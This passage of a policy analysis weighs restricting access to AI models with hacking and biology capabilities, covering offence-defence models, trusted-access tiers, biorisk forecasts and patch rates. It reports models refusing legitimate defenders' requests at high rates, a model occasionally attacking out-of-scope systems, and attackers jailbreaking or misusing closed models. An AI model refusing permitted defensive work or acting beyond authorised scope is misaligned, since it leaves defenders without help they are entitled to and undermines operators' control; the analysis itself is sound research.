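A terrorist can alter a virus so that a vaccine no longer works, but cannot easily make it pass through a good filter. Governments can also stockpile respirators and install clean-air systems before anyone knows what the next threat will be. But these defences do little against diseases that spread through sex or mosquito bites. People also have to keep using respirators until the danger has passed, whereas a vaccinated person usually stays protected for months or years without doing anything more.

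If a virus spread silently for years before making people ill, people would not know to wear respirators. Filters and lamps that run every day would still reduce its spread, and sequencing might reveal it early enough for people to start wearing them. Clean air may also reduce sick leave from flu and colds, which gives employers a reason to pay for it.

As with DNA screening, delaying attackers' access to a dangerous AI model helps most where the defensive work is already under way, such as when a government is waiting for respirators it has ordered. The table assumes that funding starts when the delay does, and its timings are rough judgements for a wealthy country.

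| Measure | Time to wide use | Main obstacle | Six months of delay | Twelve months | Thirty-six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastomeric respirators for essential workers | 1–3 years | Money and delivery plans | First deliveries | Perhaps half the workers | All of them |
| Comfortable powered respirators | 3–6 years | Design and cost | Little difference | Better prototypes | First large orders |
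| Portable air filters in clinics and schools | 1–2 years | Money and noise | Many high-risk rooms | Most clinics | Most clinics and schools |
| Far-UVC light | 5–10 years | Safety limits, evidence and cost | Little difference | Some trial results | Use in some hospitals |
| Glycol vapours for emergencies | 2–4 years | Safety and effectiveness trials | Little difference | Early results | An emergency plan, if trials succeed |
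| 100-day vaccines for well-studied virus families | 3–8 years | Prototypes, trials and factories | Little difference | Progress on a few prototypes | Possibly ready for some families |
| Broad-spectrum antivirals | 5–15 years | Science and a lack of buyers | Little difference | Little difference | More drugs in human trials |

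## Whether defenders can keep up once access is general

A restriction can end safely once defenders can keep the harm tolerable even if criminals have the capability. If defenders can never do that, governments and developers must either keep the restriction permanently or accept the danger. Whether defenders can succeed may differ between a web browser, a power station and a country facing a new virus.

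### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Analysts often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the defender has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, an invader can go round a wall that covers half of a border, but a wall along the whole border may stop him.

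They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them, defenders find D, and both search at random. The expected number that attackers know about and defenders don't is

A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10 independently, attackers will know of nine, on average, that defenders missed. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25, and if each finds 90, it falls back to nine. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Better AI models let both sides search more, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think these models could plausibly favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. Attackers would gain less early on if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

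In this model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as defenders find it, but in practice they also have to fix it and get the fix installed. If they do this for only a share p of the flaws they find, attackers can use A × (N − pD) / N flaws. When both sides search equally hard, that number keeps rising until they have found every flaw, unless p is above one-half. By November 2026, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. If p stayed that low, attackers could still use 88 of the 100 flaws after both sides had found them all.

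The long-run advantage also requires that defenders can cover every point of attack if they spend enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this for a warship under missile attack, because its defensive missiles would get in each other's way. They leave pathogens to future work, but a contagious virus, unlike a software attack, needs many unprotected people to keep spreading, which helps defenders. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, an outbreak shrinks once respirators, clean air and vaccines prevent more than 80 per cent of those infections. A country could therefore be well defended while many people remained unprotected, though the first victims would still fall ill.

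### Defenders with a newer model

Defenders may have a newer model than attackers by the time a capability spreads. They may then need to fix only the flaws that the attackers' current model can find, rather than every flaw. Suppose the older model can find 300 of a program's 1,000 flaws. If a defender fixed 300 flaws at random, an attacker could still find about 210. But if the newer model finds the same 300 and more, and the defender fixes them all, an attacker with the older model finds none to exploit.

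Defenders must also finish in time. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, and Tuskira estimated that a fix takes three to five months to reach users. A company that started on the day a closed model came out might just finish before attackers had an equally capable open one, and would then have to start again with the next model. Some attackers will use the newest closed model itself, by stealing or jailbreaking it.

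*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) highlights organisations with little money and old computers, which face better-equipped attackers but cannot use AI defences. A whole country can be in the same position if high prices or another government's export controls cut it off from the best models. Cheap attacks also endanger organisations that were once too unimportant to target. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that attackers used to ignore many unusual or custom-built systems because breaking into them took too much work. The median cost of an AI break-in on one of AISI's simulated networks was $168, and a criminal might spend that much to attack a dentist's network that would never have been worth a week's work.

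An attacker may also need only one gap to get in. If a company has 1,000 computers, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being up to date, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is out of date. But getting into one computer is rarely enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers commonly need several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. If an intruder has to take five more steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of detection, the company has about a two-thirds chance of catching them.

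A newer model helps defenders less when most of their work happens in factories and clinics. Even if AI had designed the Covid vaccines instantly, most of the wait would have remained, because the vaccines still had to be tested, made and delivered.

### A "permanent advantage for defenders"

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a June announcement, ends with the hope of "a permanent advantage for defenders". Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, including power, water and healthcare companies. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, but less than four months later it judged that comparable models had arrived.

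Some evidence supports the hope that defenders can keep up. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian firms without it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers paid for finding flaws reported about half as many in those firms' code and more in other companies' code, so some of the benefit may have reached companies without access.

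Firms disclosed about three times as many flaws, but attackers exploited the same number within a month of disclosure. The share exploited therefore fell by about two-thirds, even though there were just as many attacks. The result is still reassuring, because attackers did not take advantage of the extra disclosures. But these firms had Mythos months before most attackers had an open equivalent, so their experience cannot show whether defenders will keep their advantage once access is general.

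Contests between AI systems are also somewhat encouraging for defenders. In a DARPA competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one system found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent, or about four-fifths of those it found. This is well above the one-half that defenders need in the modified version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. However, the system only had to write the patches, and the competition did not test how well they could be installed in places such as hospitals.

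*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which attackers broke in. Multi-stage attacks often failed to finish within the 15-minute limit, whereas a real attacker may have weeks. Still, the results show that attackers don't automatically win when both sides have similar tools and equal time.

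Companies that own their code and can update it automatically could plausibly have a lasting advantage over attackers. This would still depend on developers giving defenders each new model first, and on defenders repeating their defensive work every time.

### The case for lasting denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. It begins with the premise that AI could let small groups do harm that once required a state, such as engineering a disease or damaging a power grid.

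Hendrycks and colleagues hold that attackers have the advantage in both biology and cybersecurity. A virus copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure, and operators of critical infrastructure may leave software unpatched for years because they cannot switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. They would share technology freely where it favours defence, and restrict it where it favours attack and the harm could be catastrophic. Where it favours attack but the harm would stay local, they consider the question open to debate.

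The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the claim about biology some support, citing a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. But Hendrycks and colleagues mainly discuss cures, and respirators and clean air can protect people without a cure. Attackers could lose their advantage once enough people have this protection. The argument would then justify denying access for some years, but not permanently.

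Another premise is that governments cannot rely on threats to restrain terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can deter each other, partly by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable than states, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

The remaining premise is that denying access can work. Under the proposal, sellers of advanced chips would need licences and would record where each chip went. Chips could check their own location and switch off if smuggled abroad. Companies would protect their models' weights, check the identity of users who wanted access to dangerous capabilities, and never publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

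Hendrycks and colleagues support the focus on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. This shows that more computing power produces a better model, but not that reaching a given capability will always take the same amount. If training costs kept falling as fast as in Pilz and colleagues' image-recognition example, matching a $100 million model would cost about $100,000 after five and a half years. Toner objects to permanent denial because inspectors would then have to watch every university and many small companies.

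The plan also depends on other governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that weights can be secured against a superpower's spies, so they aim only to keep the weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them. Every state that obtained or built a dangerous model would therefore have to guard it too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to do so out of self-interest, and point out that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

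In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards so that terrorists cannot choose whichever country's models are less strict. Michael O'Hanlon supports basic safety standards but warns that computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear plants because they are not housed in large, distinctive buildings.

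### The vulnerable world

The extreme case for denial would be a technology so destructive and easy to use that no defence could keep up. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a few people would use one, but they would destroy many cities.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. A weapon could be harder to make than the imaginary bomb and still cause this. If five people with moderate skills could spend a year making a virus that killed billions, one successful group would be enough.

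Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true. He thinks a general defence against such weapons would require surveillance so thorough that the police could stop almost anyone who began preparing an attack. In one version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. Such a system would give a government enormous power over its citizens, but he sets aside most of the objections to it.

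A vulnerability can also close if people develop affordable protection. Bostrom therefore sees some value in buying time, especially while laboratories can screen the few people able to make a new weapon, which still requires specialist equipment. But he does not think changing the order in which technologies arrive can solve the problem if attackers permanently keep the advantage.

### Resilience through ordinary policy

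Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power companies test their systems with AI, to reward people who report flaws, and to improve DNA screening. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws. For years, some of these tools have been better than people at finding certain kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they funded much of the work and had better access to their own systems. The comparison is less reassuring for recent AI models, which can also turn a flaw into a working attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the internet's early years were painful, when teenagers could bring down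 major websites, and that the spread of AI may not go smoothly either.

They call denial brittle because it relies on a single barrier. To enforce it, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones, and might come to control what researchers can publish. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences.

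Resilience is also hard to put into practice because it needs legislators, agencies and many private organisations to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has not been good at coordinating this kind of work. Controlling a few AI companies looks easier. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time, so they and their opponents could support the same short delay while disagreeing about what should follow it.

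### When a restriction could end

The table gives rough judgements of what defenders would need to achieve in each field before general access became tolerable. A few attacks would still succeed even if defenders achieved this.

| Field | What would make general access tolerable | Main obstacle | What delay can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with automatic updates | Makers fix the flaws that attackers' models can find | Each new model finds more | Cover the months after each new model |
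| Hospitals, small firms and old industrial equipment | Owners replace, protect or disconnect vulnerable systems | Money, staff and planned shutdowns | Cover part of a gap of several years |
| Airborne viruses | Enough people have protection for any outbreak to shrink | Years of spending, then upkeep | Cover part of a gap of several years |
| A weapon with no feasible defence | Nothing | Whether such a weapon is possible is unknown | Remove some months of danger, with no end date |

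If defenders eventually gain the advantage, a restriction can end once their defensive work is complete, even if attackers then get full access. If attackers keep the advantage, a delay only removes the danger during the months it lasts. With a constant 1 per cent chance of a major attack in each month of general access, a six-month delay lowers the chance of at least one over ten years from 70 to 68 per cent. Keeping the risk low for the whole decade would require restricting access for all ten years, even as the cost of matching the restricted model fell.

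### Slowing the frontier itself

Some proposals in 2026 went further and called for slowing the development of the most capable models. Whether this gives defenders more time depends on what other developers do. Suppose a company plans to give defenders a new model in January, and an open-weight model is due to match it in June. If the company waits until April but open-weight developers don't slow down, attackers still get the capability in June, and defenders have two months with the model instead of five.

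If open-weight developers rely on the company's ideas or its model's answers, they may also fall three months behind schedule. Defenders still get five months with the model, but that period starts and ends later. The delay gives them more time for work that doesn't need the model, such as delivering respirators or replacing old hospital computers, but no more time to search their code with it.

A lasting slowdown could have a different effect from a single pause. If every developer worked at half speed, a lead that now takes five months to close would take ten. But open-weight developers would have to slow down too, and cheaper chips would make that harder to enforce. If the leading companies stopped while others continued, defenders would eventually lose the advantage of a newer model.

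Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary halt, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could reliably check for secret work. They think the threat of sabotage might delay superintelligence instead. Such a delay would do little to keep criminals from getting capabilities that leading models already have.

A company that mainly wants to give defenders more time to prepare for misuse may do better to finish the model on schedule and delay only its general release. If the model were finished in January, defenders could start work then, whether an open-weight equivalent arrived in June or September.

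## What restricted access costs

When a company withholds a model from general release, it also keeps the model from most of the people who could use it for defence. Filters meant for criminals also hinder students and scientists. Some of these effects weaken the defences that the delay is supposed to help.

### Joshua Saxe's argument

In July 2026 the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions on AI models' hacking capabilities make society much less safe. He says open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can remove their refusals and train them further for hacking. In his view, attackers therefore have little reason to rely on closed models, where the developer's staff may notice and block them.

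Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe thinks they also have more to gain, because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation without AI. He concludes that restricting closed models mainly weakens defenders. He would offer advanced hacking help widely and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and quick responses. Those are also misuse safeguards, so his objection is to refusals and limited access.

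Saxe is largely right about open models, which AISI found to be four to seven months behind in hacking. But when he published, GLM-5.3 was still six weeks from release, and Mythos's ability to write exploits was not yet freely available. A short lag limits what restricting access can achieve, but the restriction still has some value.

The claim that attackers avoid monitored models has less support. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Closed models are most tempting to attackers when those models are far ahead of open ones, which is also when restricting them gains the most time. Monitoring would also have to work fast, since an AI-run attack can take less than a day.

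Defenders' greater numbers and computing power help less when there are too few people to make repairs. Patch the Planet, a project by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, looks for flaws in open-source software. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October Patch the Planet had 1,995 findings in 68 software projects, but people had written only 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466 of them. Saxe also wants defenders to fix exposed administrator pages, missing multi-factor authentication and outdated software. Much of that work doesn't require a model that can write exploits.

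His point about skilled teams leaves out novices, who could gain far more from AI. He adds that attackers have so far used AI mostly to improve familiar tactics such as phishing. That may mean the danger is smaller than feared, or that restrictions are working.

Saxe's conclusion therefore holds best for capabilities that open models already have, because withholding them delays almost no attackers and still hinders defenders. For capabilities that only closed models have, the conclusion depends on attackers not using those models.

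Saxe has a separate reason for wanting American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He fears that democracies will otherwise run much of their computing on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. He considers this far more dangerous than the extra help that stronger American models would give attackers. Hugging Face has already used a Chinese model to defend itself, but Saxe offers no example of such a model sabotaging its users.

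### Legitimate requests that models refuse

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, a figure that includes answers too vague to be useful. The refusal rate was 43.8 per cent for requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3 per cent for analysing malware and zero for reading system logs.

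Students who explained that they were authorised defenders were refused 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for everyone else. When the researchers reworded those requests to leave out the explanation, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. But a model cannot safely accept such a claim without proof, because the Chinese hackers who used Claude Code also claimed to be doing defensive testing.

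A student who is refused can reword the request, but an automated agent refused halfway through a repair may leave the system exposed. These models are too old to show how often current models refuse, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August.

Published refusal rates for the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons are much lower. Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's improved classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues later reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000.

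Those averages include millions of people who never ask about viruses. If 1 per cent of requests concerned biology and all the refusals were among them, biologists would have 5 per cent of their requests refused. The share could be much higher for someone developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus.

### How companies vet defenders

Trusted access is the main reply to Saxe. OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check and, since September, have also needed a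 hardware-backed passkey to keep their access.

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model but leaves the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for a tool to bypass a Mac's password protection and decrypt Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, helped. Even Red users had met frequent refusals with the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3 per cent of OpenAI's advanced test requests.

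The tiers still differed in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in a test of writing exploits for known flaws in programs such as GitLab. kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every task.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision | Limit on users |
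|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | None | 25 |

A small testing firm without industry accreditation can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. If approval takes a month, the firm loses a fifth of a five-month head start. Approval changes only the hacking safeguards, so it doesn't help a virologist whose requests the biology filters block.

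### Defenders left outside

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic had estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Daybreak's members would be at most a few per cent of that number. The Vanguard USA also reports researchers' complaints that Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models.

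The day after GPT-6 Cyber's release, the software developer Andrew O'Shei wrote in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricting the model gives large companies a head start but leaves volunteer maintainers exposed. This is only partly true, because both AI companies' vetting programmes accept individuals. A maintainer with a paid Claude account and a passport can apply for Defense Access, but not for the tier that permits writing exploits. For many maintainers, lack of time to deal with reports is probably a greater obstacle.

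Small firms may benefit without being vetted themselves. OpenAI supplies its models to security companies that build them into products and services (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Anthropic likewise lets approved firms use Claude on a customer's behalf, provided the customer receives only work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

Free access reaches some organisations that could not pay. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that Anthropic has offered up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with smaller governments eligible for up to $100,000 each. If every award were $100,000, the credits would reach 150 of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is much larger, but the subsidised access lasts six months, according to Exame.

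Poorer countries have had less help. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, and national bodies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine among those with access. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 of the 100-million-token runs in AISI's network tests. Countries outside the programme still benefit when defenders inside it fix widely used products. For example, Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and owners anywhere can install the manufacturer's updates.

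### Misuse by people inside

Admitting more defenders also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Suppose each approved user has a one-in-10,000 chance each month of misusing the model or losing control of the account. The chance of at least one such case in six months is then 3 per cent with 50 users and 95 per cent with 5,000.

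A company can close a stolen account, so one theft doesn't end the delay for everyone, as publishing the model's weights would. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their programs' digital keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one. Its Red Team Access also requires background checks.

A trustworthy user can cause harm by accident if the model attacks the wrong target. kv.by reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber left out-of-scope systems alone in 99.93 per cent of cases, and in every case when it had additional protective instructions. Without those instructions, 10,000 similar runs would produce about seven unauthorised attacks, though ordinary work may present fewer opportunities to go out of scope than the test did.

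### Power over who gets access

Vetting lets a few companies decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers, among other things, how well the applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This makes sense when places are scarce, but it favours a large security supplier over a dentist with an old computer. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the American government. A foreign electricity company might hesitate to tell that government which parts of its own grid it wants to attack in a test.

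The companies also learn a lot about their customers' weaknesses. Anthropic keeps most members' requests to look for misuse, and those records may describe unrepaired flaws in banks and power stations. The company plans to let eligible organisations store the data in systems they control.

Governments with privileged access can use it for attack as well as defence. An agency with an unrestricted model might be tempted to keep secret the software flaws it finds, as America's National Security Agency did with the one that WannaCry exploited.

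Developers could reduce these dangers by publishing how many applicants they reject and letting an outside body hear appeals. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. Open models also limit this power, since a company can withhold a capability only until someone releases an open equivalent. But each new model gives the company something else to withhold, so a series of temporary restrictions could give it lasting control.

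### When a long restriction ends suddenly

Organisations without trusted access may receive a much stronger model on the same day as attackers, with no chance to practise beforehand. The developer of the closed model may not control that date, because a rival can publish an open equivalent without warning.

A long restriction can also cause several capabilities to arrive at once, leaving the same few technicians to deal with them all. Gradual release avoids much of this problem. OpenAI, for example, plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to the remaining Red customers in stages. A developer could also relax safeguards on an older model once an open-weight model matches it, while keeping them on its newest model. Defenders could then practise with a capability that attackers already have, at little extra risk.

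### When restriction does net harm

The exposure model can include the cost to defenders. Suppose a restriction delays attackers by a months and keeps the model from ordinary defenders for b months. Let s be the share of defensive work that people with trusted access do, and v the speed at which the others work without the model, as a fraction of their speed with it. If the work takes longer than the restriction lasts, the average exposure window shortens by

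a − (1 − s)(1 − v)b

months. The conversion rate, φ, is this number divided by a. In the table, defenders without the model work at half speed, so v is 0.5.

| Attackers' delay (a) | Ordinary defenders' wait (b) | Share of work with trusted access (s) | Change in exposure | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months | 0 | 2.5 months shorter | 0.5 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 0 | 1 month longer | −0.5 |
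| 2 months | 6 months | 0.8 | 1.4 months shorter | 0.7 |
| 0.2 months | 6 months | 0.8 | 0.4 months longer | −2 |

In this model, a restriction cannot lengthen the exposure if defenders get the capability at least as early as attackers. It does net harm when defenders wait much longer than attackers, need the AI model for much of their work, and mostly lack trusted access. This could happen if attackers jailbreak the AI model or switch to an open equivalent, while defenders' employers forbid both.

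Restricting access to a model can delay novices but leave defenders less prepared for experts. A novice might have to wait five months for an open model, while an expert breaks the safeguards in six hours and then faces defenders who have lost months of the model's help. If experts would cause most of the damage, the restriction could do more harm than good.

Restricting access to Mythos probably shortened the overall period of exposure to attackers, at least less skilled ones. The large software companies that could use it best had access, and hospitals' slowest work, such as replacing old machines, barely depended on the model. The case for restriction is weaker where open models already match the restricted capabilities, or where biology filters slow vaccine researchers more than they delay attackers.

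## What a month of delay is worth

A month of delay is worth more when the danger is greater and when defenders use more of the time. Let r be the extra chance of a disaster in each month of exposure, and H the harm a disaster would do. As before, φ is the number of months of exposure that each month of delay removes. The expected harm that a month of delay prevents is then

φ × r × H

Forecasters have estimated both r and H for biological attacks, but the best figures for hacking measure only how quickly companies fix flaws they already know about.

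### What forecasters expect from biological misuse

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how their answers would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities.

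The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also gives estimates for another scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. There the risk was 1.25 per cent without safeguards and DNA screening, and 0.4 per cent with them. The study's abstract gives the 0.4 per cent after the 1.5 per cent, which makes the reduction look larger than it was.

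The experts who estimated the fall to 0.4 per cent also assumed that leading models were required to keep their weights private and resist jailbreaks, and that major economies made DNA companies screen both customers and orders. Safeguards alone would presumably achieve less.

In the virology scenario, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic, or 0.1 points for each month. Every epidemic in the forecast kills more than 100,000 people, so each month of exposure adds at least 100 expected deaths.

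The true number could be much higher, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people may go on to kill millions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from individuals and very small groups. Righetti starts with the number of people at each level of training, then estimates how many of them could make a virus, could get past practical obstacles such as DNA screening, and would want to try. Finally, he estimates how likely the virus is to spread and how many people it would kill.

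Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000. The two estimates are not independent, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first, and he worked on the survey and used its results.

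| Estimate | What AI adds in a year | Deaths prevented by a month of delay at φ = 1 | At φ = 0.5 | At φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, AI matches the best virologists | 1.2 percentage points | At least 100 | At least 50 | 0 |
| Survey, half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.95 percentage points | At least 79 | At least 40 | 0 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 deaths | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| Righetti | 12,000 deaths | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

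Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, a figure from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. At that value, 100 deaths come to $875 million and 1,000 deaths to $8.75 billion.

His figure of 14,000 deaths may be too low for this purpose, because it appears to be the median of his simulations, and rare, very deadly epidemics raise an average more than a median. His central estimates are a 1.05 per cent chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if one happens, which multiply to about 26,000 deaths.

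Safeguards delay novices longest. The central estimates in Righetti's model imply that novices, meaning people without a doctorate in laboratory biology, account for almost nine-tenths of the increase in attacks.

### Reasons to doubt the added risk

When the survey came out, OpenAI's o3 had already matched top virologists on the virology test. The Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that it did so in April 2025, though most of the experts surveyed had not expected this until after 2030. If the experts were right about how much this would increase the yearly risk, that risk had already risen fivefold.

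A later panel seemed to disagree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts about the 2025 trial in which AI did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. The panel's median risk estimate for 2028, made before its members learned the results, was again 0.3 per cent, under a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels were different, and some members may not have known about o3. Still, the estimate suggests that passing a written test adds much less than 1.2 percentage points to the risk.

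Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent. They also considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it. That result raised their median forecast from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, or an extra 33 deaths a month if each outbreak kills 100,000. The laboratory evidence therefore supports about a third of the first figure in the table, and only if better models produce such a result.

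Older forecasts point to an even smaller increase. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates that experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to be 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than in the years before. This estimate covers all new technology, not just AI, but the forecasters may have been considering only larger pandemics.

### What five months does for known software flaws

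Half of the flaws in third-party software are still open after 358 days, according to *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) by Veracode, which sells software scans. Analysts estimated this half-life from scans of 1.6 million applications, which compared the outside components in each application with a database of known flaws. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes an IBM and Red Hat report that cites the figure.

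If companies fix flaws at a steady rate, the share they close in t days is

1 − 2^(−t/358)

A five-month (152-day) delay closes about 25 per cent. If defenders used only half of it, the gain would be 14 per cent, and if they used none of it (φ = 0), there would be no gain.

In practice, companies fix flaws more slowly as the flaws age. The formula predicts that 24 per cent of flaws will be open after two years and 3 per cent after five, but Veracode found 31 and 8 per cent. Companies fix the easy flaws first, so in five months they close only about 17 per cent of those already more than a year old. New flaws also keep arriving. The share of organisations with flaws open for more than a year rose from 74 to 82 per cent in a year.

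None of this covers undiscovered flaws. The Linux flaw that Claude helped to exploit had existed for about ten years, but figures like Veracode's could not include it until someone reported it. A delay may help a great deal with such flaws if defenders use a new model to search for them, or very little if they don't, and the half-life can't be used to predict which will happen.

Fixing a quarter of a company's flaws could prevent much less than a quarter of the damage, or much more. If ten flaws would each let an attacker in, and each has an independent 25 per cent chance of being fixed, the chance that all ten are fixed is about one in a million. But only 11.3 per cent of the flaws Veracode found were both severe and likely to be exploited, so a company that fixed those first could prevent much of the damage with comparatively few repairs.

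Nobody seems to have published a sound estimate of the losses that five more months of repairs would prevent. IBM and Red Hat estimate that fixing a hypothetical flaw in 285,000 Java applications would cost $712.5 million, at 20 hours per application and $125 an hour. Losses from attacks could be far larger than that repair cost, or zero if nobody exploited the flaw.

### What the safeguards cost

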